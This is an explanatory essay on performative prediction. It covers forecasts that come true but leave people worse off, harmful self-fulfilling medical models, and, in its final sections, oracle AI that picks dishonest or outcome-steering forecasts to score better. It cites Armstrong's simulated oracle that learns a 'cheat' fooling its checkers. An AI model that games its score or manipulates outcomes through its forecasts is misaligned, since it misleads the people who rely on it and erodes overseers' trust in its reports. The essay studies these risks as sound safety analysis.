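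A central predictor publishes a forecast of each player's action. Players weigh it against their own private expectation of what their neighbours will do. The weight they give the forecast, called trust, is a probability that they update by Bayes' rule according to how well the forecast and their own expectation predicted the last round. Suppose a player's trust is 0.5, the forecast gave her neighbour a 10% chance of cooperating, and she expected 80%. If the neighbour defects, her trust rises to 0.82. If he cooperates, it falls to 0.11. Inaccurate forecasts therefore reduce the predictor's influence and accurate ones increase it, even when they forecast general defection.

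An accurate forecast can leave people worse off than an inaccurate one. In a game with three players who all know each other and fully trust the forecast, the threshold is two cooperators. If the forecast is that A and B will cooperate and C will not, all three do as predicted and their endowments are safe. If the forecast is that nobody will cooperate, nobody does, so the forecast is equally accurate but the group misses the threshold. If the forecast is that only A will cooperate, B and C each see that they are needed and cooperate, while A sees that cooperating would make no difference and does not. The group reaches the threshold even though the forecast is wrong about all three players.

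Góis and colleagues then prove a theorem about retraining, in which each new forecast copies what the players did last time. The theorem assumes full trust, a fully connected graph (so that everyone belongs to one group), forecasts of 0 or 1 for each player, and a threshold of at least two cooperators. Under these conditions, the number of cooperators settles within two steps. The probability that anyone cooperates from the second step on is O(1/N), where N is the number of players, meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/N as the number of players grows.

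The proof goes through the possible starting forecasts. Take 20 players and a threshold of ten:

- If the forecast names ten cooperators, each of them sees nine others and knows that she is needed. The rest see ten and know that they are not. Everyone does as predicted, and retraining changes nothing.
- If it names nine cooperators, the 11 players it expects to defect each see nine others and cooperate, while the nine named cooperators see only eight and defect. The group reaches the threshold once. The next forecast names 11 cooperators, so nobody is pivotal and everyone defects.
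- If it names any other number, nobody is pivotal and everyone defects at once.

Once everyone has defected, the next forecast is that nobody will cooperate. Nobody is pivotal under that forecast either, so everyone defects again and the forecast comes true in every later round. Starting with a very optimistic forecast does no better than starting with a pessimistic one, because players who expect 15 others to cooperate see no need to join in.

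The theorem assumes a starting forecast drawn at random from a distribution spread over the possible numbers of cooperators. With 20 players, retraining reaches the good outcome from only one of the 21 possible starting forecasts, or about 5% of the time if all are equally likely. With 1,000 players, it would do so about 0.1% of the time. The forecasts are perfect in both the good and bad stable outcomes, but the average payoff in the 20-player group is 0.9 in the good one and 0.6 in the bad one.

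Góis and colleagues describe this as retraining that minimizes welfare. They treat all outcomes below the threshold as equally bad, ignoring what players lose by cooperating in vain. If that loss is counted, players would do even worse when nine of them cooperated in vain, with an average payoff of 0.51.

### Training for accuracy and training for welfare

The researchers also simulated games of 20 rounds between 20 players on a network in which a few people had many neighbours and most had few. Each player's group consisted of herself and her neighbours. Players started with a trust of 0.5 and privately expected each neighbour to cooperate with probability 0.8. A neural network took everyone's last action as input and predicted the next one.

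The network trained for accuracy produced very low cooperation at every threshold tested except 0.2 and 0.3. All the network designs tested reached perfect accuracy, but few groups succeeded. Accounting for how players adapt to forecasts during training made no qualitative difference, so the problem was not simply that retraining leaves out the forecasts' effect on players. The pattern also held for 16 players on a grid.

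The exceptions at 0.2 and 0.3 probably arise because most groups in this network are small, so a low threshold often requires only one cooperator. A forecast that everyone will defect then turns out wrong, because each player sees that her group needs her and nobody else will act, so she cooperates. When every group needs at least two cooperators, that forecast is always self-fulfilling under full trust.

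When the researchers trained the network for welfare, more groups succeeded but accuracy fell. At a threshold of 50%, they found a range of predictors for which improving either accuracy or success would worsen the other. At thresholds close to 100%, few groups succeeded even when the network was trained for welfare. In some networks of neighbours, no forecast, accurate or not, can lead every group to succeed.

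The trade-off can be unavoidable, as in a chain of three players where A and C each know only B. If each group needs two thirds of its members to cooperate, all three groups succeed only if everyone cooperates. But if B knew that A and C were cooperating, she would rather defect, because her group would succeed without her. The only self-fulfilling forecast is that everyone defects. To keep B cooperating, a predictor has to give her a partly wrong forecast, which lowers her trust. In one case that Góis and colleagues work out, the best long-run policy for welfare is to let everyone defect occasionally, because an accurate forecast of failure restores B's trust.

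The welfare-trained network also had access to the players' decision rule, an advantage few real designers have. In a related test, when the researchers left the effect of forecasts on trust out of the training signal, cooperation peaked at around 0.4, then fell to about 0.1 and did not recover.

### What depends on the game

The theorem's bleak probabilities are specific to this game. Its players cooperate only when they are pivotal, so a good outcome requires a forecast of exactly the right number. In the drought example, residents instead save water when they expect most others to, and any starting forecast of 0.5 or higher leads to a full reservoir. If all starting forecasts are equally likely, retraining leads to a full reservoir half the time.

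The result also depends on the random start. If a group already had exactly the required number of cooperators, the predictor would have an accurate record to copy, and retraining under full trust would preserve the good outcome. The players are simulated, so the results do not measure how often real people would follow a forecast into general defection. The more limited conclusion that carries over from the game is that when people's choices depend on what they expect of each other, several accurate forecasts may exist, and the one that retraining finds may not be good for them.

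### How much should stability change anyone's mind?

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a deployed predictor has produced a good world or a bad one, and learns that it is stable. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of a good world = old odds × P(stable | good) / P(stable | bad).

The final fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours a good world. Learners of the kind Farina and Perdomo studied reach a stable mixture however people respond, so they reach one in both good and bad worlds. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and so is their ratio. Suppose a predictor passes a stability test 98% of the time in good worlds and 95% of the time in bad ones. An observer who gave a good world a 50% chance should raise that to 50.8% after a pass. A failure would lower it to about 29%, but failures would be rare.

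The same reasoning applies to the collective risk game. Someone who knows its rules should expect a retrained predictor to end in the bad world. Seeing that the predictor has settled gives them no further evidence of this, because it settles wherever it starts.

Stable predictions are some evidence that people are doing well when instability itself is harmful. If forecasts swing from week to week, households and firms may be unable to plan, and a stable predictor at least rules out that kind of harm. An observer who thinks many bad worlds are bad for this reason should use a likelihood ratio noticeably above 1. The update still wouldn't help the observer tell which of two stable worlds they are in.

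An observer who sees that 90% of households save water, and knows what the reservoir needs, can conclude that the town is doing well. This conclusion rests on the level of saving and a standard for judging it, not on the agreement between the forecast and the outcome, which would be just as close if both were 10%.

Predictions that match outcomes in a sample may not match them in the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish predictions that affect a sample, such as an app's existing users, from predictions that affect the whole population of potential users. They find that in the worst case, the sample "deceptively" fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, so data collected under an influential predictor may be a poor guide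 to people outside the sample.

### When predictions have little influence

The best reply is that many predictors barely affect the people they describe. If every available model leads to nearly the same world, people fare about equally well under all of them, so a stable model cannot be much worse for them than the rest.

This reply has a precise form. Let w(z) measure how well a person with data z fares, let W(θ) be the average of w(z) over the data that θ induces, and let L now be the fastest rate at which w can change as the data change. The distance between two data distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. A standard result, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use in their proof that retraining converges, implies that the average of w differs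 between the two distributions by at most L times this distance. By the definition of the sensitivity ε, the distance is itself at most ε times the distance between the models. Therefore

|W(θ) − W(θ′)| ≤ Lε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the settings of the two models.

For example, suppose the event is that a jobseeker finds work, and welfare is the share of jobseekers who do, so L is 1. Suppose also that announcing a chance of p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.05p. Changing the forecast can then only move the employment rate between 20% and 25%. The stable forecast is about 21%, so people do at most about four points worse under it than under any other forecast.

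The reassurance comes entirely from ε being small. The bound holds for any two models, stable or not, and does not depend on their prediction error. A forecaster who announced 90% would be badly wrong, since only 24.5% would find work, yet jobseekers would do slightly better than under the stable forecast. The bound also does not imply that jobseekers do well. If they would do badly under every possible forecast, a small ε means only that the choice of forecast makes little difference.

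Influence can also be weak enough for retraining to converge but strong enough to matter for welfare. If the true chance of finding work is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, retraining leads to a stable forecast of 0.4, and 40% find work. Announcing 1 would be inaccurate, but 70% would find work. (Whether a predictor ought to announce an inaccurate forecast is a separate question.) The bound gives no protection in the drought example, because moving the forecast from 0.49 to 0.50 raises saving by 80 percentage points, and no finite ε describes that response.

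The assumption that predictions have little influence is hardest to defend for AI systems that many people trust. Suppose a forecast affects only the jobseekers who believe it, so that the true chance of finding work is 0.2 + 0.5tp, where p is the forecast chance and t is the share who believe it. Changing the forecast can then move the employment rate by up to five percentage points if one in ten jobseekers believe it, and by up to 50 if they all do, even though the model and the jobseekers' circumstances are the same. In Góis and colleagues' model, players trust a predictor more after it has been accurate. If people treat AI systems the same way, a long record of accurate predictions will make it harder to assume that the predictions have little influence.

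## How can a medical model stay accurate while harming patients?

A medical model can stay accurate while harming patients if doctors withhold an effective treatment from the patients it predicts will do badly. Those patients then do worse without it, which fits the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers train a model on past records to predict who will live at least six months, and the centre then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts.

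Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, which in this example don't respond at all. The centre is therefore withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would help, while still giving it to patients who gain nothing. The model had learned how long patients live when everyone gets radiotherapy, but the centre needed to know how much radiotherapy would help each patient.

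### A clinic with two groups of patients

A hypothetical clinic treats two equally large groups of patients, and 70% of group A and 50% of group B survive. A model trained on the clinic's records predicts exactly these rates. The clinic then withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%. Group A still gets treatment and its survival rate stays at 70%, but group B's falls to 20%. Of every 200 patients, 90 now survive instead of 120.

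Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who have an outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of patients who died who had the worse one.

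| Per 200 patients | Everyone treated | Group B untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in A and B | 70 and 50 | 70 and 20 |
| Deaths in A and B | 30 and 50 | 30 and 80 |
| Share of survivors who are in A | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| Share of deaths that are in B | 62.5% | 72.7% |
| AUC | 0.604 | 0.753 |

The model and its predictions are the same in both columns. Its AUC rises because 30 people in group B who would have survived with treatment now die.

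If the clinic retrains the model, the new one predicts 70% and 20%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its squared error is 0.185, compared with 0.23 for the original model when everyone was treated. Group B is still below the cutoff, so the clinic keeps withholding treatment, the next round of data looks the same, and the model is performatively stable. No other single model is stable. The clinic would treat group B only if a model predicted a survival rate of at least 60%, but only 50% would then survive. Retraining would lower the forecast to 50%, and the clinic would stop the treatment again.

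A cutoff of 40% would allow two stable models, as in the drought example, because a forecast of either 50% or 20% for group B would come true. The clinic would end up with one or the other depending on whether it had been treating group B when it collected its first data.

### When better discrimination means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, which is narrower than the usual meaning. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the previous treatment policy. Their results rest on these assumptions:

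- The treatment and the outcome are both yes-or-no, and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast.
- The old policy was to treat everyone or to treat no one.
- The new policy uses a cutoff, and treats one group but not the other.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Suppose a clinic starts reserving a treatment for patients with good forecasts. If the treatment doesn't reduce any group's chance of survival, the model is self-fulfilling. If the clinic used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that loses it, the model is also harmful. Neither condition depends on how well the model discriminated in the old data, so a good result in a validation study doesn't rule out harm.

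These conditions are realistic. A treatment often helps some patients more than others without harming any of them. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Even if the treatment in the illustration were weaker, so that withholding it lowered group B's survival from 50% to 33%, the AUC would still rise to 0.68.

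A rise in AUC can also be good news. Only one group's treatment changes, so a rise means that the outcomes of the two groups have moved further apart. Whether this is good depends on which group changed, as the paper sets out for each case:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
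| Patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes a common use of risk models. If doctors start giving an effective preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, those people's heart attack rate moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would end a policy that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only when a hospital has already deployed a model without a proper evaluation and needs to work out whether it did harm.

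### Calibration before and after deployment

The clinic's original model does fail one check. It still predicts 50% survival for group B, where only 20% now survive, so it is no longer calibrated. (Its squared error is no help, because a forecast of 50% is equally far from survival and death. The error stays at 0.23.)

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a calibrated model which changes outcomes must lose its calibration. Suppose the model correctly predicts each group's survival rate under the old policy. It can be calibrated after deployment only if those rates stay the same. The change in a group's survival rate is

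(new policy − old policy) × (survival if treated − survival if untreated),

where a policy counts as 1 if it treats the group and 0 if it does not. This product is zero only if the group's treatment stays the same or makes no difference to survival. The paper concludes that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

That is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects.

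The same algebra applies to the clinic's retrained model. It learned from data in which group B was already untreated, and deploying it changes nothing, so it is calibrated both before and after deployment. It also isn't harmful by the paper's definition, since no group does worse than under the policy it replaced. An evaluation that uses the previous model's data as its baseline will therefore miss the harm that began with the original model.

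### Evidence from intensive care

The best-documented cases involve patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, whose prognosis usually comes from a doctor rather than a model. If tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, who dies after such a decision. The decision may have been reasonable, but because he died, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that in one group of patients, almost all deaths from brain injury came after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

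Once a patient's life support ends, researchers cannot observe how that patient would have done with continued treatment. Patients who stay on life support are a poor comparison because doctors often continue treatment when the signs are better. Randomly assigning patients to continue or stop treatment would mean overriding their wishes and those of their families.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 1,431 patients from one centre who had died while their chances of recovery were still unclear. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, perhaps after less aggressive care. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up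 and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | Every expert gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% of cases |
| 10% or more | 14.2% of cases | 1.3% of cases |

The 63.8% figure is easy to misread because a case counted if just one expert in the group was optimistic. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The study shows that specialists often disagree about whether a patient had any chance of recovery, but not how many patients would have recovered.

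Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. They checked for four warning signs: absent eye reflexes, a highly abnormal EEG, no response in the brain's cortex to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of a protein that indicates nerve damage. When they used results from the first week, one of the 15 patients with two or more signs recovered well, as did five of the 18 with only one. When they used results up to day 14, none of the 16 patients with two or more signs recovered well.

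This suggests that a poor prognosis is usually right when it rests on several tests repeated over two weeks. Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies in South Korea and Italy that also found no false alarms for any recommended pair of tests. Withdrawal of life support had little or no influence on those results. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* likewise reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite poor findings. However, zero recoveries out of 16 is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. Doctors in the German study also knew the test results, which could have affected care after the first four weeks.

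The risk is greater when doctors decide early. At the centre that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals of life support for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial protocol under which doctors should not withdraw life support for neurological reasons alone in the first 72 hours.

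These studies provide good evidence that prognoses lead to deaths that then seem to confirm them, but only weak evidence about how many of those patients would otherwise have recovered. None of the studies measures the effect of deploying a machine-learning model.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how retraining could add to the harm. A model helps decide who is offered ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. It predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital requires at least 10%. These patients go without ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save similar patients, the hospital's data won't show the improvement, because none of them receive ECMO.

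### Monitoring accuracy or monitoring patients

Many proposals for monitoring medical AI concentrate on predictive performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for statistically valid checks on whether performance has worsened, including within specific patient groups. In the illustration, a check based on AUC would show an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, which they say focuses mainly on predictive performance.

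Updating a model whose performance has declined can also undo a benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors act on the warning and prevent the problem, so the model appears to overestimate risk. Suppose that 40% of high-risk patients develop low blood pressure without early treatment and 15% with it, and that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. When the model predicts 40%, doctors treat these patients and only 15% develop low blood pressure. The retrained model predicts 15%, so doctors stop treating and the rate returns to 40%. Further retraining alternates between the 40% and 15% forecasts, as it did with the traffic jams on the bridge. Retraining repeatedly cancels the helpful policy here because treatment makes the forecast that prompted it inaccurate, whereas in the two-group clinic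 it keeps the harmful policy in place.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This would limit the distortion, but it wouldn't help group B. Even if the clinic ignored every death that followed its decision to withhold treatment, the model would only go back to predicting 50%, still below the 60% cutoff.

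Balcarcel and colleagues discuss a remedy called prediction under intervention, in which the model estimates a patient's outcome under each possible treatment so that doctors can compare the forecasts. For group B, these would be 50% with treatment and 20% without, a strong reason to treat. The data for this comparison are hard to get. When the clinic treated everyone, its records contained no untreated patients. Under the new policy, they contain only treated patients from group A and untreated ones from group B. The missing comparison has to come from a randomised trial, or from other records if researchers assume they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients.

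Van Amsterdam and colleagues also propose tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes directly, although other changes at a hospital can distort a before-and-after comparison. They consider the best test to be a trial that gives the model to some caregivers and not others. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test of whether predictions affect outcomes, with a version that hospitals can repeat as conditions change. A positive result would show that a model's predictions affect outcomes, but not whether they improve them. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publishing prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

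### Can calibration drift reveal the harm?

The calibration theorem also supports a defense of ordinary monitoring. If using a calibrated model changes survival, its calibration has to drift, so a hospital that watches calibration closely should see the harm before retraining hides it. In the illustration, the model predicts that ten of the first 20 untreated patients in group B will survive, but only about four do. If the true survival rate were still 50%, four or fewer would survive about 0.6% of the time.

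*Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that hospitals should treat calibration error over time as a primary measure of clinical risk, and report how long and how severe each period of instability is. In the clinic, this would reveal the problem at first. But after retraining, the error would drop to zero and the record would show one bad period followed by lasting stability, even though the 30 extra deaths per 200 patients continued. To keep detecting the problem, the clinic would have to keep comparing outcomes with the original model's forecasts after replacing it, and investigate the cause of any gap before retraining.

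Lower survival than predicted suggests harm if a group has just lost a treatment, and fewer complications than predicted suggest benefit if a group has just gained one. Either result may have another explanation, since calibration also drifts when the patients, the measurements or the way a hospital works change. The clinic therefore needs to record who received treatment as well as who survived.

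Even careful monitoring of this kind would miss harm that began before the model was introduced. If doctors were already withholding treatment from group B, the first model would predict 20% survival, the clinic would continue as before, and monitoring would detect no drift. Similarly, a model trained on records of patients who died after doctors withdrew life support could be well calibrated from its first day in use, even if some of those patients would have recovered with continued support.

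## What would a forecasting oracle do once its forecasts are believed?

The medical models only made forecasts, and the harm came from what doctors did with them. AI safety researchers have proposed restricting much more capable AI systems in a similar way, as oracles that only answer questions or make forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, explains that an oracle could be useful yet safer than a system that acts, because it does not pursue goals of its own in the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, adds that an oracle's narrower task may make it easier to align.

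When people believe an oracle, its forecasts affect the world by changing what they do. If it forecasts that share prices will rise or fall, people buy or sell accordingly, which moves prices in the forecast direction. Hudson and Treutlein also mention online prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner, where a low probability may suggest a hidden flaw and put people off. When several forecasts would each come true if believed, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives, so the choice depends on how its designers train it.

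### Armstrong's donor

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that a forecast can come true and still be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give as much as £2 million. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give. He then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If he adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. These predictions would be the same if he added or subtracted only a penny, and they don't depend on the £1 million he first meant to give.

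Armstrong concedes that such a donor is far-fetched. The example works only because the donation follows the prediction pound for pound. If the donor moves 90% of the way from £1 million to the predicted amount and then subtracts £1, the accurate prediction is £999,990, so the charity loses £10. If he moves 99.9% of the way, it loses £1,000. A small effect like the £1 subtraction leads to an extreme outcome only when outcomes follow forecasts almost exactly.

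Armstrong thinks large effects are more plausible when a forecast makes people change their plans. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an oracle for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, she assumes the oracle has foreseen a disaster, closes the company and earns nothing. If the answer is $10 million, she looks for the one project that could earn that much, cancels everything else to pay for it, and the project succeeds. Either forecast comes true, but she can't learn from it what she would have earned if she hadn't asked. He even imagines a profit figure whose digits encode a hint for building a superintelligence, and the superintelligence then earns exactly that amount.

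### The same world under different training

In a small simulation, Armstrong compared oracles that face the same world but learn in different ways. Each oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, and the average and spread of the random outcome that follows depend on that number. Two forecasts, −2 and 4, each equal the average outcome they lead to. But outcomes vary so much after a forecast of 4 that its average squared error is 16. A forecast of 2.5 represents cheating, such as tricking the people who check the answers, and has no error.

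| How the oracle learns | Forecast it settles on | Average squared error when people see the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error | 2.5 | 0 |
| Learns only from rounds in which nobody sees its forecast | 1 | 2 |

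The averaging oracle treats outcomes as if its forecasts did not affect them, and it ends with the largest errors. When it reaches −5, it stays there only because the simulation allows nothing lower. An oracle that chooses forecasts by their error does better, and with enough options to try, it finds the cheat. Its record therefore improves when people should stop trusting it. The oracle in the last row learns the average outcome when nobody sees its forecast, which is 1. When people see that forecast, the average outcome is 2.

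### Choosing forecasts for their score

Oesterheld and colleagues study an oracle that picks whichever forecast has the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers respond so that the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. Under squared error, 10% and 90% are equally good, with an error of 0.09, as in the drought example. A forecast of 100% is better than both, because a run then happens 94.6% of the time and the error is only 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, with an error of 0.078. An oracle that minimizes expected squared error would therefore announce that a run is certain. This overstates the danger by about five percentage points and makes a run more likely than any forecast that comes true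 would.

The formula for the expected error, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², explains why (q is again the true frequency). Moving the forecast from 90% to 91% puts it 0.4 points away from the truth, which adds only about 0.00001 to the second term because the gap is squared. It also makes a run more likely and so easier to predict, which cuts the first term by 0.005. The slightly inaccurate forecast therefore has a lower expected error than the accurate one. For squared error, the gain in predictability disappears only if the fixed point is exactly 50% or if small changes in the forecast have no effect there.

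Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, people can respond in a way that makes a false forecast score better than the only true one, even when their response dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that if the rule is smooth and the response is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1, no forecast strictly between the extremes is both a fixed point (a forecast that is true once people respond to it) and the best-scoring choice.

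The errors can be large. For a yes-or-no question under squared error, if a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most half a point, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 25 points, and some cases reach that limit. The researchers also generated 1,000 random ways in which the probabilities of five outcomes might respond to a forecast. In the 948 cases where they found the best-scoring forecast, its average distance from the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about how far off an oracle would be if it put one outcome seven points too high and another seven points too low. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this toy setting. The responses were linear and random, so the figures don't estimate how wrong a real oracle would be.

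### What a better scoring rule can fix

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the oracle's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, by penalizing some errors much more heavily than others. Suppose the true probability can move as much as the forecast does, and the designer wants forecasts within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes the same small error about 130,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. A model trained this way may forecast badly where the penalties are small, and they prove that every rule with the same guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially.

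With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives the same guarantee. Some error is unavoidable, and when the forecast's influence is weak, that error is at least proportional to the influence.

Even where the rule works, it doesn't make the oracle indifferent between fixed points. It favours either the highest or the lowest of them. Under the rule that the paper constructs, an honest forecast scores better the more probable it makes whichever outcome the designer lists first. If the designer lists "bank run" first, the oracle will forecast about 90%. If "no bank run" comes first, it will forecast a run with a probability of about 10%. Both forecasts are nearly honest, and the order of two labels decides whether the bank is likely to survive. Getting an oracle to be honest and getting it to give the better of two honest forecasts are separate problems. (Whether it ought to make that choice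 at all is a question for later.)

### Settling at a fixed point

A designer can remove the reward for small lies by treating the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast. One way to do this is with a stop-gradient. Many machine-learning systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that lowers its error. A stop-gradient makes the training program treat a quantity, in this case the outcome, as a constant when it calculates that direction.

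In the example where an event happens with frequency 0.2 + 0.5p when the forecast is p, a program that includes the forecast's effect on the event lowers the forecast to the performative optimum, zero. With a stop-gradient, the program treats the frequency as fixed at whatever the current forecast leads to. A forecast of 0.4 leads to a frequency of 0.4, so training stays there because no small change to the forecast reduces the error while the frequency is held fixed.

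Oesterheld and colleagues find that retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets with many small traders also lead to forecasts at or near fixed points under suitable conditions. They suggest that such an oracle could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. But the fixed point it reaches can still depend on where training starts. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 59% leads to 10%, while retraining from 61% leads to 90%. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* also warns that oracles trained with stop-gradients may still optimize outcomes while finding a fixed point, and that this could have bad consequences.

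### Would ordinary training produce a manipulative oracle?

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine can forecast almost anything. An engineer doubts that it evaluates how its forecasts affect events, because it keeps a set of probabilities and its answers aren't separate from the probabilities it assigns to what it will observe. A mathematician adds that a learning algorithm need not arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its predictions could also cycle or keep changing without ever settling.

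John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, made the sceptical case and offered a prize for a clear account of what could go wrong. He argued that machine-learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A forecasting system might have learned that a machine on somebody's desk usually forecasts correctly, but it has no information identifying itself as that machine. Training also usually searches for settings that fit a fixed set of past records. Forecasts can't change those records, so training doesn't reward forecasts for changing the future.

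Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that this holds only if developers train the model on existing records and then freeze it. They might instead let it make forecasts and then train it on the outcomes. He argued that if this training consists of making random changes and keeping whatever works, it will favour models that account for their own influence, because their forecasts come true more often. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, than the design he had in mind. Finnveden worried that developers could end up using reinforcement learning while thinking they were only training a predictor.

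*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways a model could come to make forecasts that steer events. The model may learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies, or a training method that keeps the best performers from a population of models, may favour forecasts that steer events even if gradient descent doesn't. A model trained only on old records may also generalize unexpectedly once people start acting on its forecasts.

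That last possibility is the main subject of Hudson and Treutlein's essay. In historical data, the oracle's forecast never affected the outcome, so the data cannot distinguish a model that forecasts what will happen once people hear the forecast from one that forecasts what would have happened without it. The data also cannot distinguish a model that reports its estimated probabilities from one that reports whatever will score best. The last two models behave differently only after deployment. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the oracle announced 80%, and a 30% chance if it announced 30%. The expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21, so a model that maximizes its score will announce 80%, while one that reports its estimates could announce either.

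Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting, which is simpler because the model doesn't have to calculate what will score best. But they think the safest kind of oracle, one that ignores every effect of its forecasts, is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely. The sceptics therefore have good reason for their claims about what training on past data rewards, but the same data give little assurance about what the model will do once people believe its forecasts.

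### Why would a fixed point be bad?

A sceptic could instead accept that retraining ends at a fixed point, but argue that nothing in the process works against people's interests, so there is no obvious reason to worry about where it ends.

Hudson and Treutlein offer some support for this view. A forecast affects events through the people who hear it. If they hear that their plan will end badly for them, they can change the plan, and the forecast won't come true. Forecasts that do come true should therefore tend to look acceptable to their audience. This protection is weaker when nobody can see which action causes the harm. It fails when a bad outcome results from many people each doing what is sensible for them, as when investors sell because they have heard that the market will fall.

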